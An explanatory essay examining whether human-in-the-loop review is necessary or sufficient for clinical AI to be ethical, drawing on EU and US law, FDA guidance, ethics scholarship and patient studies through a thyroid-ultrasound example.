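# Is a human in the loop necessary for a clinical AI system to be ethical?

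## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and who requires it?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician or a patient a patient-specific prediction, diagnosis or recommendation. Some of these systems are simple, such as an alert that two drugs interact or a reminder that a blood test is due. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from many past cases instead of being given them by a person. These programs estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, search scans for tumours or draft treatment plans. Many guidelines, laws and clinicians treat such a system as ethically acceptable because a human can follow its advice or override it. Ethicists, lawyers and doctors dispute whether the human is enough to make the system ethical, and whether a system could be ethical without one.

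A clinical AI system with a human in the loop usually takes in patient data, such as laboratory values, a scan or notes from the record, and produces a risk score, a suspected diagnosis or a suggested next step. A clinician then considers this output alongside everything else relevant to the case, and either accepts it or substitutes their own judgement.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, gives an ordinary example. An endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule, or small lump. It looks like a benign cyst to the endocrinologist, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist follows the tool, the patient may undergo a biopsy and further care for a harmless cyst. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to write a note, reassure a worried patient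 and defend the decision not to biopsy. If they override the tool and it turns out to be right, the patient's cancer has gone undiagnosed and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

The endocrinologist in this example has full power to overrule the software. The ethical value of that power is harder to judge, partly because people use "human in the loop" to mean several different things.

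### Four arrangements, and more than one loop

Medicine took the phrase "human in the loop" from engineering, where a control loop is a cycle in which a machine measures something, acts on it and measures again. A human is in the loop when the cycle cannot complete without them. It is useful to distinguish four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What people do | How it might look in the thyroid clinic |
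|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person reviews each output before it takes effect | The endocrinologist looks at the tool's warning and at the scan before anyone books a biopsy |
| Human on the loop | A person monitors the running system and can intervene, without approving each output | The tool books biopsies itself; a radiologist watches the bookings and can halt them |
| Human in command | People decide whether, when and how the system runs at all | The hospital buys the tool, restricts it to adult patients and withdraws it if it performs badly |
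| Human out of the loop | Nobody reviews the outputs or monitors the running system | The tool books biopsies and no one is watching |

These arrangements can combine. For example, a hospital may have people in command of a tool but no one reviewing its output. For the purposes of medical ethics, an autonomous system is one whose output takes effect in care without a clinician checking it first. Such a system may have a human on the loop or no one watching it at all.

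The medical literature uses "human in the loop" more loosely. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a survey of the field, defines human-in-the-loop oversight as the continued involvement of qualified professionals, who review outputs and correct them where necessary before they influence a patient's care. This definition matches the table, but the survey also counts radiologists who label scans while a model is in development, including those who label only the cases that an algorithm has picked out as uncertain or especially informative. A radiologist who did that work three years ago knows nothing about the patient with the nodule. The ethical argument concerns the narrower arrangement, in which a person reviews each output for this patient before it takes effect.

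Even in the narrow sense, one patient passes through several loops. Suppose the endocrinologist also orders a blood test. Laboratory software converts a chemical or optical signal into a number, and the endocrinologist sees only the number, so no treating clinician is in that loop. The endocrinologist does check the tool's output at the ultrasound machine. If a biopsy follows, a pathologist examines the cells, and the result may show that the endocrinologist, the tool or both were wrong. The patient can refuse the biopsy at any point.

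People the patient never meets also oversee medical AI. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes governance at three levels. Some is central, such as review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or by national accreditation laboratories. Some is local, since a hospital has to find out whether a product works in its own environment. Much of it falls to the individual provider, who presumably knows the patient. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. On the same afternoon, there may be one for the biopsy but not for the blood result.

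### The override view and its two claims

Clinicians and researchers often present the treating provider as the safeguard that matters most. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound*, a review of tools much like the one in the example, describes software that suggests when a nodule warrants a needle biopsy, how long to wait before the next scan and when to refer the patient to a surgeon. The review says that these suggestions are all auxiliary and that licensed clinicians must confirm the final decision. It also says the suggestions are most useful to clinicians without professional training in thyroid imaging, but those clinicians may be the least able to recognise a bad one. Medical Protection, which supports doctors and dentists in legal and professional disputes, reports that most current frameworks, including its own, emphasise systems in which a clinician supervises, validates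 and signs off the output.

Critics also describe the idea as common. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, says the phrase "human-in-the-loop" often reassures readers that the physician keeps the final say, but that having the final say is not enough if the physician cannot see how uncertain the model is. Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight "widely invoked as a safeguard" in *Who's really in the loop* (Lancet, 2026), but doubt that it protects patients much.

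A rule that a clinician must confirm each decision does not imply that the system is ethical once a clinician has done so. People tend to make that inference without stating it. It amounts to the override view, which holds that a clinical AI system is ethical because a human can follow or override its advice.

The word "because" combines two claims that need separate tests. A sufficient condition is enough to produce the result. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet an uncovered lawn, but it is not necessary, since a sprinkler would also wet it. A necessary condition is one without which the result cannot occur. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it is not sufficient, since a car with a full tank and a dead battery will not start.

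According to the sufficiency claim, the thyroid clinic's tool is ethical as long as the endocrinologist can overrule it, even if it is inaccurate, was trained on patients unlike the one being treated, or wastes money. According to the necessity claim, the tool cannot be ethical without a clinician who can overrule it, even if it is accurate and fair and the patient badly needs an answer that no clinician is free to give.

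A human in the loop could be necessary for an ethical system without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. A single unethical system that a clinician was able to overrule would disprove sufficiency, and a single ethical system without such a clinician would disprove necessity. Evidence against one claim need not count against the other. If clinicians missed most of a tool's mistakes, that would count against sufficiency, but a defender of necessity could answer that no decent system may go without even an unreliable check. If a tool ran safely and fairly for years with no one reviewing its outputs, that would count against necessity but leave open whether a clinician suffices where one is present.

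The claim that a human in the loop is necessary also varies in strength. The strongest version requires a person to review every output. A weaker version requires only that someone monitor the running system. The weakest requires only that people remain in command, which probably few people would reject, since someone has to decide to install the software. A writer who says that medical AI "needs human oversight" may mean any of these, not necessarily the strongest.

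### What European law requires

Laws and official guidance also vary in what they require of the human. A rule may require presence, meaning that a person takes part before the decision takes effect. It may require power, meaning that this person can reject the output or stop the machine. Or it may require competence, meaning that the person understands the system and the case well enough to know when to reject the output. An exhausted junior doctor who clicks "confirm" on every thyroid alert is present and, on paper, has the power to reject each one.

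The older of the two main European rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the cases of contract and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision may be based on health data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case suitable safeguards must be in place.

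As long as the endocrinologist really decides about the biopsy, Article 22 does not apply. If the clinic let the tool book biopsies by itself, the Article probably would apply, but it would not forbid the practice outright. A patient who explicitly consented could receive an automated decision and ask for a human to intervene afterwards. On this reading, European data protection law makes human involvement a default that the patient may waive, which is a weaker position than holding that no automated decision could be acceptable.

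The text of Article 22 refers only to human presence, but regulators have interpreted it to require that the person also have power and competence. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), requires oversight to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. A clinic therefore could not argue that its processing was no longer solely automated just because a clerk pressed a button. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is and at which stage.

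The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission presented a package of digital reforms in November 2025. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the package included a proposal to change the Article, and that a draft compromise among the member states later dropped the proposal. EDRi, which campaigns for digital rights and opposed the proposal, describes it as weakening the Article. The data half of the package was still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

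*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must have the means to become competent. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. They must also have the power to ignore the system, to override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar.

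*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers (hospitals and other organisations that use a system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It also makes keeping a human in command a legal duty. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

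Article 14 requires a person to approve each output for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which covers tasks like picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though this requirement does not apply in some police, migration and border cases. The Article has no equivalent rule for medical devices. Toro-Tobon and colleagues list the EU among the bodies that recommend clinician review and approval before anyone acts on an AI output, but the law's wording is less strict. A thyroid tool with a radiologist on the loop could perhaps comply, if that measure were proportionate to the risk.

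Advice to hospitals tends to go further than the text of the law. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured protocols for overriding a system and displays that explain its outputs. It also warns that clinicians may make the opposite error to automation bias, trusting the tool when it agrees with their first impression and dismissing it when it does not. The endocrinologist who dismisses the warning about the nodule may be exercising sound judgement or making this error, and an observer cannot tell which from the override alone.

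These oversight duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Medical devices belong to the later group. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, also from a law firm, reports that the political agreement of 7 May 2026 confirmed that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to these devices in addition to the existing device regulations, after manufacturers had asked whether they would. A thyroid tool on the European market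 as a high-risk medical device would have until August 2028.

### The American exemption for software that a professional can check

American device law uses the reviewing clinician differently, as a reason to leave software alone. With the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

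1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or offers one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

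The fourth criterion adds conditions to the idea of an override. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that a professional can judge whether it suits their own patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease names the practice guidelines behind the list and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, so a doctor who disagrees can see which step they disagree with.

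The FDA also requires that the professional have time to check the software. It does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because that time is unlikely to be available. The agency is concerned about automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because no prompt came (errors of omission), and it expects the bias to grow when people must hurry. So the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it intends to regulate software that sorts patients into a care pathway if they have acute back pain after an injury, but not if their back pain is chronic.

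The time limit predates the 2026 guidance. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA used to discuss the limit under the third criterion and now discusses it under the fourth, with the same practical effect. The FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical, so developers have to guess whether the limit applies to many hospital decisions.

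The thyroid tool fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. The FDA's examples of device software include programs that determine the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. The endocrinologist's freedom to overrule the tool does not change that classification. A program that proposed a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings, rather than from the image, could escape enforcement if a professional reviewed, revised and finalised the text.

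For a limited class of software, American law therefore accepts a clinician who can check the reasoning as a substitute for a regulator who checks the product. This is a weaker version of the sufficiency claim. It does not support the necessity claim, because software that no clinician can check in time becomes a regulated device and may still reach the market. Toro-Tobon and colleagues list the FDA among the bodies that recommend clinician approval of AI outputs, but the 2026 guidance, which is not binding, is narrower and does not require a clinician to approve every output of every system.

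The fourth criterion protects the professional's power to decide and supplies the information a competent check would need. The FDA presumes competence, since it counts only licensed, registered or certified practitioners as professionals. Like Article 14, the criterion governs what the software lets a clinician do, and neither rule guarantees that any clinician will carry out the review. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the legal status of the decision depends on whether someone reviewed it.

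### International and professional guidance

The World Health Organization also recommends that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. This calls for both presence and power, and is closer to the strict human-in-the-loop arrangement than the wording of Article 14 is. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists puts more weight on competence. NZ Doctor's *AI used for treatment must have doctor oversight, says College* reports that the college has issued position statements on autonomous AI and on generative AI, which produces text or images. The college wants a specialist doctor to oversee any AI used in treating patients, so oversight by a general practitioner would presumably not be enough, even if they could override the AI.

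How much these rules matter depends on the product. Regulators examine diagnostic AI in radiology, including the thyroid tool, as medical device software. However, emergency departments often use risk scores that the hospital or a neighbouring institution developed, and family doctors have begun to use general-purpose generative AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe both as often unregulated. When software is unregulated, the clinician who reads its output may be the only person who checks it.

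## Why do people think a human decision-maker makes clinical AI ethical?

Laws and guidelines that require a clinician to review an AI output rarely explain why. Defenders of the requirement give at least five reasons: clinicians catch mistakes, somebody has to answer for the decision, patients deserve to have a person decide about them, treatment depends on what the patient values, and patients cannot trust a machine. These reasons rest on different premises, and they do not all require the same person to be involved.

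### Correcting errors and supplying context

The most obvious reason to include a clinician is to make decisions more accurate. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in the law article *Humans in the Loop* that a person may fix a plain mistake, adapt a generally sound recommendation to an unusual case, or counteract a bias in the software. As an example of adapting a recommendation, they imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and for anyone in a hospital that has no blood to give. A doctor who knows that a transfusion isn't possible can adjust the estimate.

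The article also describes a case from outside medicine, in which Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. The system charged people and began taking money from their wages without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases a person had reviewed. Human review probably helped a great deal, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. Even so, nobody would call a process ethical if nearly half its accusations were false.

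This argument works only if the software makes mistakes, the clinician can recognise them, and the clinician fixes more mistakes than they introduce by overruling correct outputs. The first premise is safe to assume. The other two depend on the tool and the setting, and are sometimes false. *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024) describes an experiment in which physicians who received a little accurate information about a model's recommendations performed worse than the model alone. When all three premises are true, the clinician improves the system, but it may still not be good enough, so the argument doesn't show that having a clinician is sufficient. It supports the claim that a clinician is necessary, but only for tasks where nothing else, such as better software or a second test, would catch the errors equally well. The right person to check the output also depends on the error.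 A radiologist is best placed to spot a misread scan, while the treating doctor or the patient is more likely to know about any transfusions.

*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) also raises a longer-term worry from earlier legal scholarship. If every clinician in a specialty followed the software, the specialty could become a "diagnostic monoculture" in which nobody discovers better treatments. This is a good reason to keep some doctors practising independently, but not necessarily to have a doctor review every output.

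### Someone who can answer for the decision

If a patient dies of a cancer that the clinic missed, the family can reasonably expect somebody to explain what happened and accept blame, and software can do neither. Drabiak points out that doctors, unlike machines, have duties of truthfulness, confidentiality, reasonable care and loyalty to the patient. *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare* (Lysaght, Lim and colleagues, 2019) holds that the doctor is legally and morally responsible for a decision, whether or not AI assisted. On this view, a doctor has to make the decision because otherwise nobody could be held responsible for it.

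Only people can be responsible, but they could include the engineers who designed the tool and the managers who bought it, as well as the clinician who uses it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that the human in the loop may legitimately bear responsibility if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, they say, the person may be only a "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who takes the blame for an event they could not affect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the research, finds that many studies leave the clinician responsible, even though the software's design can influence what clinicians notice and which patients they treat as urgent.

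The argument therefore supports the claim that someone must be answerable for the tool. That person could be a hospital manager in charge of it, unless autonomous systems create responsibility gaps that no manager can fill. The argument does not show that having an answerable person is enough to make the tool ethical, because having someone to blame for a missed cancer does not make the tool better at finding cancers.

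### Being treated as a person

Some writers object to automated decisions even when they are accurate. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a strong version of this objection, in which an algorithm that makes an important decision about someone reduces them to a "data shadow" (the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's phrase). On this view, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. This is the most direct argument that a human in the loop is necessary, because it would apply even if the tool were perfect. It is also controversial, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls it "neo-Luddite".

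Yet few patients would feel insulted that a laboratory analyser measures their potassium level by itself. A defender of the strong version could reply that a potassium level is only a fact about the patient, whereas a decision to operate determines what happens to them. But that reply limits the argument to decisions about treatment, which excludes many diagnostic tools.

On the weaker version, a human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the patient, considering unusual circumstances and giving reasons the patient can dispute. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy (Hirmiz, 2024), develops a related idea. It proposes that clinicians have five duties (compassion, recognition, communication, creating trust and respecting the patient's autonomy) and argues that AI has a limited capacity to fulfil any of them.

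Recognition in this sense requires someone who meets the patient. A radiologist who reads scans in another building works from an image and a few lines of history, much as the software does, so their signature adds little recognition. The treating doctor can provide recognition, perhaps without making the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price note that a doctor who delivers momentous news can add an important human element even if an algorithm alone produced the news.

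### The patient's values

Suppose two patients have the same nodule and the same small risk of cancer. One cannot bear the uncertainty and wants a biopsy, while the other dreads needles and would rather wait six months. The right decision differs between them because of these preferences, which don't appear in the scan.

Lysaght and colleagues use this kind of difference to separate diagnosis from treatment. They regard diagnosis as mainly statistical prediction, at which AI may match doctors. Choosing a treatment requires discussing the patient's values, goals and preferences, which they think humans do far better. They also wrote in 2019 that AI could not yet detect social cues, but that claim needs fresh evidence because chatbots that can hold long conversations with patients have since come into wide use. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay in Frontiers in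 Medicine, raises a concern that depends less on what AI can do. It warns that a clinic that carries out AI recommendations regardless of what patients prefer brings back paternalism, in which someone else decides what is good for the patient.

If this argument is right, the human in the loop should be the patient, with a clinician to help them work out what they want. A doctor who overrules the tool because of their own preferences has not respected the patient's. The argument gives good reason to think that patients must take part in choosing treatment, but it has little bearing on a tool that only measures the nodule. The patient's participation is also not enough to make the system ethical, since a patient may choose freely based on a false estimate of risk.

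### Trust

Patients depend on doctors when they are ill and vulnerable. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that this dependence gives trust its special value in medicine, and that AI is not the kind of thing that can be trusted.

He first distinguishes trust from reliance. A burglar who plans to rob a house may rely on the owner to leave at nine every Monday, but he does not trust her to do so. A man in chronic pain trusts the family doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Some philosophers explain the difference by motive. For Russell Hardin, to trust someone is to believe that they take your interests into account because they are yours. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust depends on the other person's goodwill. Other philosophers explain the difference by obligation. On their view, I rely on you when I predict that you will do something, and I trust you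 when I judge that you ought to do it. AI has no motives and cannot bear obligations or blame, so on all these accounts it can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Hatherley then argues that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and at choosing treatments, doctors would be obliged to defer to it, as they would to any more accurate source. They would lose their epistemic authority, meaning that their judgement would no longer count most. Patients would in effect depend on the machine, and their relationship with the doctor would become shallower. Hatherley thinks the effect on trust would be small if AI remained a tool like a stethoscope.

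Defenders of human oversight can cite Hatherley's argument, but it weakens the claim that a human in the loop is enough to make clinical AI ethical. When doctors defer to the AI, a human is still in the loop and can override every output, but seldom has good reason to. Patients still lose a doctor whose own judgement guides their care. Hatherley does not try to show that this loss always outweighs a better diagnosis, so the argument does not establish that a human in the loop is necessary.

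Several authors reject Hatherley's account of trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that people can trust medical AI if we don't assume that trust holds only between humans. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues that at least one philosophical account of trust allows for trustworthy AI. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that experts agreed on a thinner definition, in which trusting an AI system means giving it discretion over a particular healthcare task. Patients can trust AI in that sense. Hatherley could accept this and still say that they have lost something else, which is dependence on a person who cares what happens to them.

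His argument also omits trust in institutions, which may matter just as much. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* agrees that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and adds that patients then have to trust programmers they will probably never meet. *Before and beyond trust* doubts that it is fair to expect the public to trust corporate developers when it has repeatedly been given reasons not to. Having a friendly doctor at the bedside does not remove those reasons, though strict regulation might.

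### Nine roles for one person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify nine roles for a human in the loop and find that policymakers rarely state which one they want the human to fill. The table applies these roles to the thyroid clinic.

| Role | What the human is there for | In the thyroid clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To improve the decision | The endocrinologist recognises a cyst that the tool has flagged as suspicious |
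| Resilience | To take over or stop a failing system | Staff switch the tool off after a faulty update and read the scans themselves |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | The endocrinologist explains why a biopsy is advisable |
| Dignitary | To protect the patient from treatment as an object | The patient discusses the decision with a person |
| Accountability | To bear liability or blame | The endocrinologist signs the biopsy order |
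| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risk | The clinic's policy names a reviewer, who may or may not review anything |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Biopsy orders wait until a person has read them |
| Warm body | To keep a job for a human | The hospital retains a radiologist whom it would otherwise replace |
| Interface | To connect people with the software | A nurse enters the symptoms and explains the result |

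People expect a human in the loop to correct errors, justify decisions and absorb blame, but these roles need different powers. To correct errors, a clinician must be able to change the system's output. To justify a decision, the clinician must understand how the system reached it, but does not need to be able to change it. Absorbing blame requires no power at all. An override button therefore equips the clinician for only some of these roles.

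The roles can also conflict. Price observes that a hospital may want doctors to make the whole system more accurate, while each patient wants the doctor to put that patient's outcome first, regardless of the average. Patients who value a human decision may not want doctors to defer to machines, and doctors may want the same thing to protect their jobs and prestige. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that professionals often present job protection as error correction. If accuracy were the real concern, a regulator could demand better software instead of a human decision-maker.

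Price also notes that designers and regulators tend to assume a well-trained doctor with time to spare. Many real clinicians are rushed, tired of computer work and not equipped to catch the software's errors, especially in places unlike the hospital where it was developed. Price's example is the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can check. Even a professional who has time to check may take the first item on a ranked list. Price was discussing the 2022 guidance, but the point applies equally to the 2026 version. Price concludes that designers should sometimes assume almost nothing about who the human will be, partly because AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce.

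### The doctor's freedom to decide

*Humans in the Loop* treats doctors' interest in keeping control with some suspicion. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* defends that control on grounds other than doctors' interests. It sets aside personal autonomy, such as a doctor's right to conscientiously object to performing an abortion, and considers only professional autonomy, the freedom to judge what is medically right for a patient. Patients may make irrational choices about their own lives, but doctors have no right to make arbitrary recommendations, because their professional freedom exists only to serve the patient's health, well-being and wishes.

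So if an AI tool is shown to serve patients better, doctors must not simply ignore it, even though using it limits their freedom. They may depart from its advice, and sometimes must, when they can argue that it is not best for the particular patient. The essay concludes that doctors still need this discretion because the tools are limited. This is an argument that a human in the loop is necessary, but better tools could weaken it.

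The essay sets three conditions for exercising the discretion:

1. **Information.** The doctor needs enough evidence about the tool and its data to judge whether a recommendation suits this patient. A full explanation of the reasoning is not always necessary, since medicine already uses treatments that work for unknown reasons, but an explanation can reveal that the tool is unreliable for people like the patient.
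2. **Competence.** The doctor must understand the tool's inputs and error rates, weigh its advice against guidelines and experience, and explain any disagreement to the patient.
3. **Voluntariness.** The doctor must be free to deviate. Staff shortages, financial targets or fear of being sued can turn recommendations into what the essay calls "quasi-commands".

A clinician who has an override button but lacks one of these conditions does not have the autonomy the essay defends. The essay warns against designs that require a doctor's review but make it more than the doctor can do.

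### Assisting, replacing and having the final say

Many professional bodies express the requirement as a slogan that AI should assist clinicians and never replace them. According to Drabiak, the American Medical Association says that AI should enhance human expertise, not try to replace doctors. Hirmiz gives the fullest argument for using AI as an assistant, by ruling out the two alternatives. A complete ban would sacrifice too much, and worries about bias, privacy and overdependence do not justify it. Hirmiz also argues that replacing clinicians would damage the relationship with patients, make errors harder to detect and leave nobody responsible for some harms.

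This is a strong case against hospitals without clinicians, but it does not show that a clinician must review each output. The duties Hirmiz lists belong to the clinician's role as a whole, and a clinic could let software handle one narrow task by itself while still employing doctors who talk to patients, comfort them and decide on treatment. Hirmiz acknowledges that the line between assisting and replacing is sometimes hard to draw, such as when several parts that each assist a clinician together replace one.

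Some frameworks go further and give a professional the final decision. Drabiak concludes that physicians must have final control, and notes that American state laws already restrict who may diagnose, treat and prescribe. Lysaght and colleagues reported in 2019 that most jurisdictions did not let algorithms be the final decision-maker. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a law Washington State passed this year that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. It presents such provisions as vital for protecting workers who might lose their jobs, which is the warm-body role of a human in the loop.

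A law that reserves a decision for doctors does not show that the decision would be unethical without one. Legislators need a further reason for such a law, and the available reasons are the ones above. In *AI4People*, an influential set of recommendations for AI in general, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) ask for less than a human decision-maker. They warn against delegating decisions that should stay "at least partly subject to human supervision and choice", which would allow a human on the loop. They also count society's underuse of AI out of fear as a harm.

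### What patients, the public and clinicians want

Supporters of the requirement can also point out that many people want it. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports that participants insisted on a human making the final decision and answering for it, however accurate the AI was. They believed AI already was, or would become, more accurate than radiologists, so doubts about its accuracy alone cannot explain their view. In another prostate cancer study that the article discusses, participants also preferred to have professionals involved, but more than half would accept autonomous decisions from an AI proven to outperform radiologists.

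*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews and long questionnaires completed by 20 people in the UK in late 2024. Participants were chosen for their range of views, and 17 described themselves as belonging to a minority or marginalised group. The researchers gave the example of DAISY, a prototype that questions emergency patients, measures their vital signs and suggests what may be wrong. A practitioner then approves, amends or rejects its findings. Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all of them worried about harms such as lost autonomy, poorer care or discrimination. They held regulators primarily responsible for dealing with these harms, even though a practitioner could overrule DAISY.

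Clinicians tend to ask for human oversight too. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (Maas, Franssen and colleagues, 2025) analysed two focus groups in the Netherlands, with 16 clinical professionals and six AI professionals. Participants proposed a human in the loop 11 times, more often than any other solution, for instance when discussing accountability. They also raised the need for safety and accuracy 13 times and for testing and validation 12 times, so they evidently did not think human oversight could replace evidence. The organisers invited people from their own networks, and some participants co-wrote the article. In *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, an interview study of medical students, interns and residents, participants wanted to verify AI outputs and doubted that a machine could replace a doctor's empathy.

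Small studies like these are better at showing why people hold a view than how many people hold it. People's reasons may also rest on mistaken beliefs. The prostate cancer patients, for example, expected professionals to manage the AI's limitations, which may not happen. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for an experiment on attitudes to AI in facial surgery, cites research that attributes reluctance to use medical algorithms partly to people overestimating how well they understand human doctors' decisions. It also reports that the public mostly blames physicians for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. Because these groups disagree, opinion surveys can't settle who should be held responsible for a mistake.

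Patients' preferences about their own care matter morally. If a patient wants a doctor to decide about her biopsy, the clinic has a good reason to provide one, even if an AI tool is more accurate. But her preference is not a reason to make another patient wait months for a specialist if he would rather have the tool's answer today.

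## Can a system be unethical even though a clinician may overrule it?

A patient may want a doctor to decide about her biopsy, but even if that doctor is attentive, expert and free to disagree with the software, other people have already made most of the decisions that shape what appears on the screen. The company that built the tool chose what it should predict and which patients' records it should learn from. Someone also chose how suspicious a nodule must look before the tool flags it, and what the tool may suggest next. Rejecting the output does not undo these choices, and the doctor may not know that anyone made them.

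The override view is naive about this because it judges a system by its last step. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* criticises the view on other grounds, calling the idea that ethical AI requires a physician as overseer "somewhat fallacious" because not every clinician can understand or rebut what the software produces. Better training might partly answer that criticism, but it would not answer the objection about design, which would apply even to a clinician who knew everything about medicine and never got tired.

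### Choices that come before the output

Any system that recommends something needs a goal, and choosing the goal is a value judgement. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review by Julian Savulescu and colleagues, gives the example of prolonging life and improving its quality. Almost everyone accepts both as aims of medicine, but a treatment that serves one may harm the other, and people disagree about what makes a life good. Designers also often can't directly measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. One risk score described in the review used patients' past medical spending as a proxy for how much care they needed.

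Next, the designers decide whose records the program learns from. Google trained the skin-disease model behind its DermAssist app on 16,530 samples, and only 46 of them came from people with the darkest of the six skin types that dermatologists distinguish. Of the 4,146 samples Google used to validate the model, one came from this group. A single sample is almost no evidence of how well the model works for people with very dark skin. Google released the app directly to patients in Europe, so patients often had to decide for themselves whether to believe it. Leaving people out is sometimes acceptable, though. Researchers at Cambridge built a breast cancer algorithm on data from almost a million women and excluded men, in whom the disease is rare and behaves differently. This seems defensible as long as nobody uses the algorithm to treat men.

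The designers must also set a threshold that balances false alarms against missed cases. Suppose 1,000 patients with nodules visit the thyroid clinic and 50 of them have cancer. On a cautious setting, the tool flags 49 of the cancers and 300 harmless nodules, while on a stricter setting it flags 45 of the cancers and 100 harmless nodules. The cautious setting finds four more cancers but also raises 200 more false alarms, each of which may lead to a biopsy and weeks of worry. Medical research can supply these numbers, but it cannot determine whether finding four more cancers is worth 200 more false alarms. An endocrinologist who thinks it isn't can dismiss individual flags, but unless the tool displays its underlying scores, she cannot tell which flags the stricter setting would have left out.

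*Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports critics' claim that Google accepted many false positives from DermAssist, particularly in dark-skinned patients, to avoid missing melanomas. The review also sees an advantage in such thresholds, because developers have to state error rates when they test a system, which lets the public debate them, whereas doctors often leave their own thresholds unspoken. This is a fair point, but public debate helps only if the developers publish the rates and somebody with the power to change the threshold listens.

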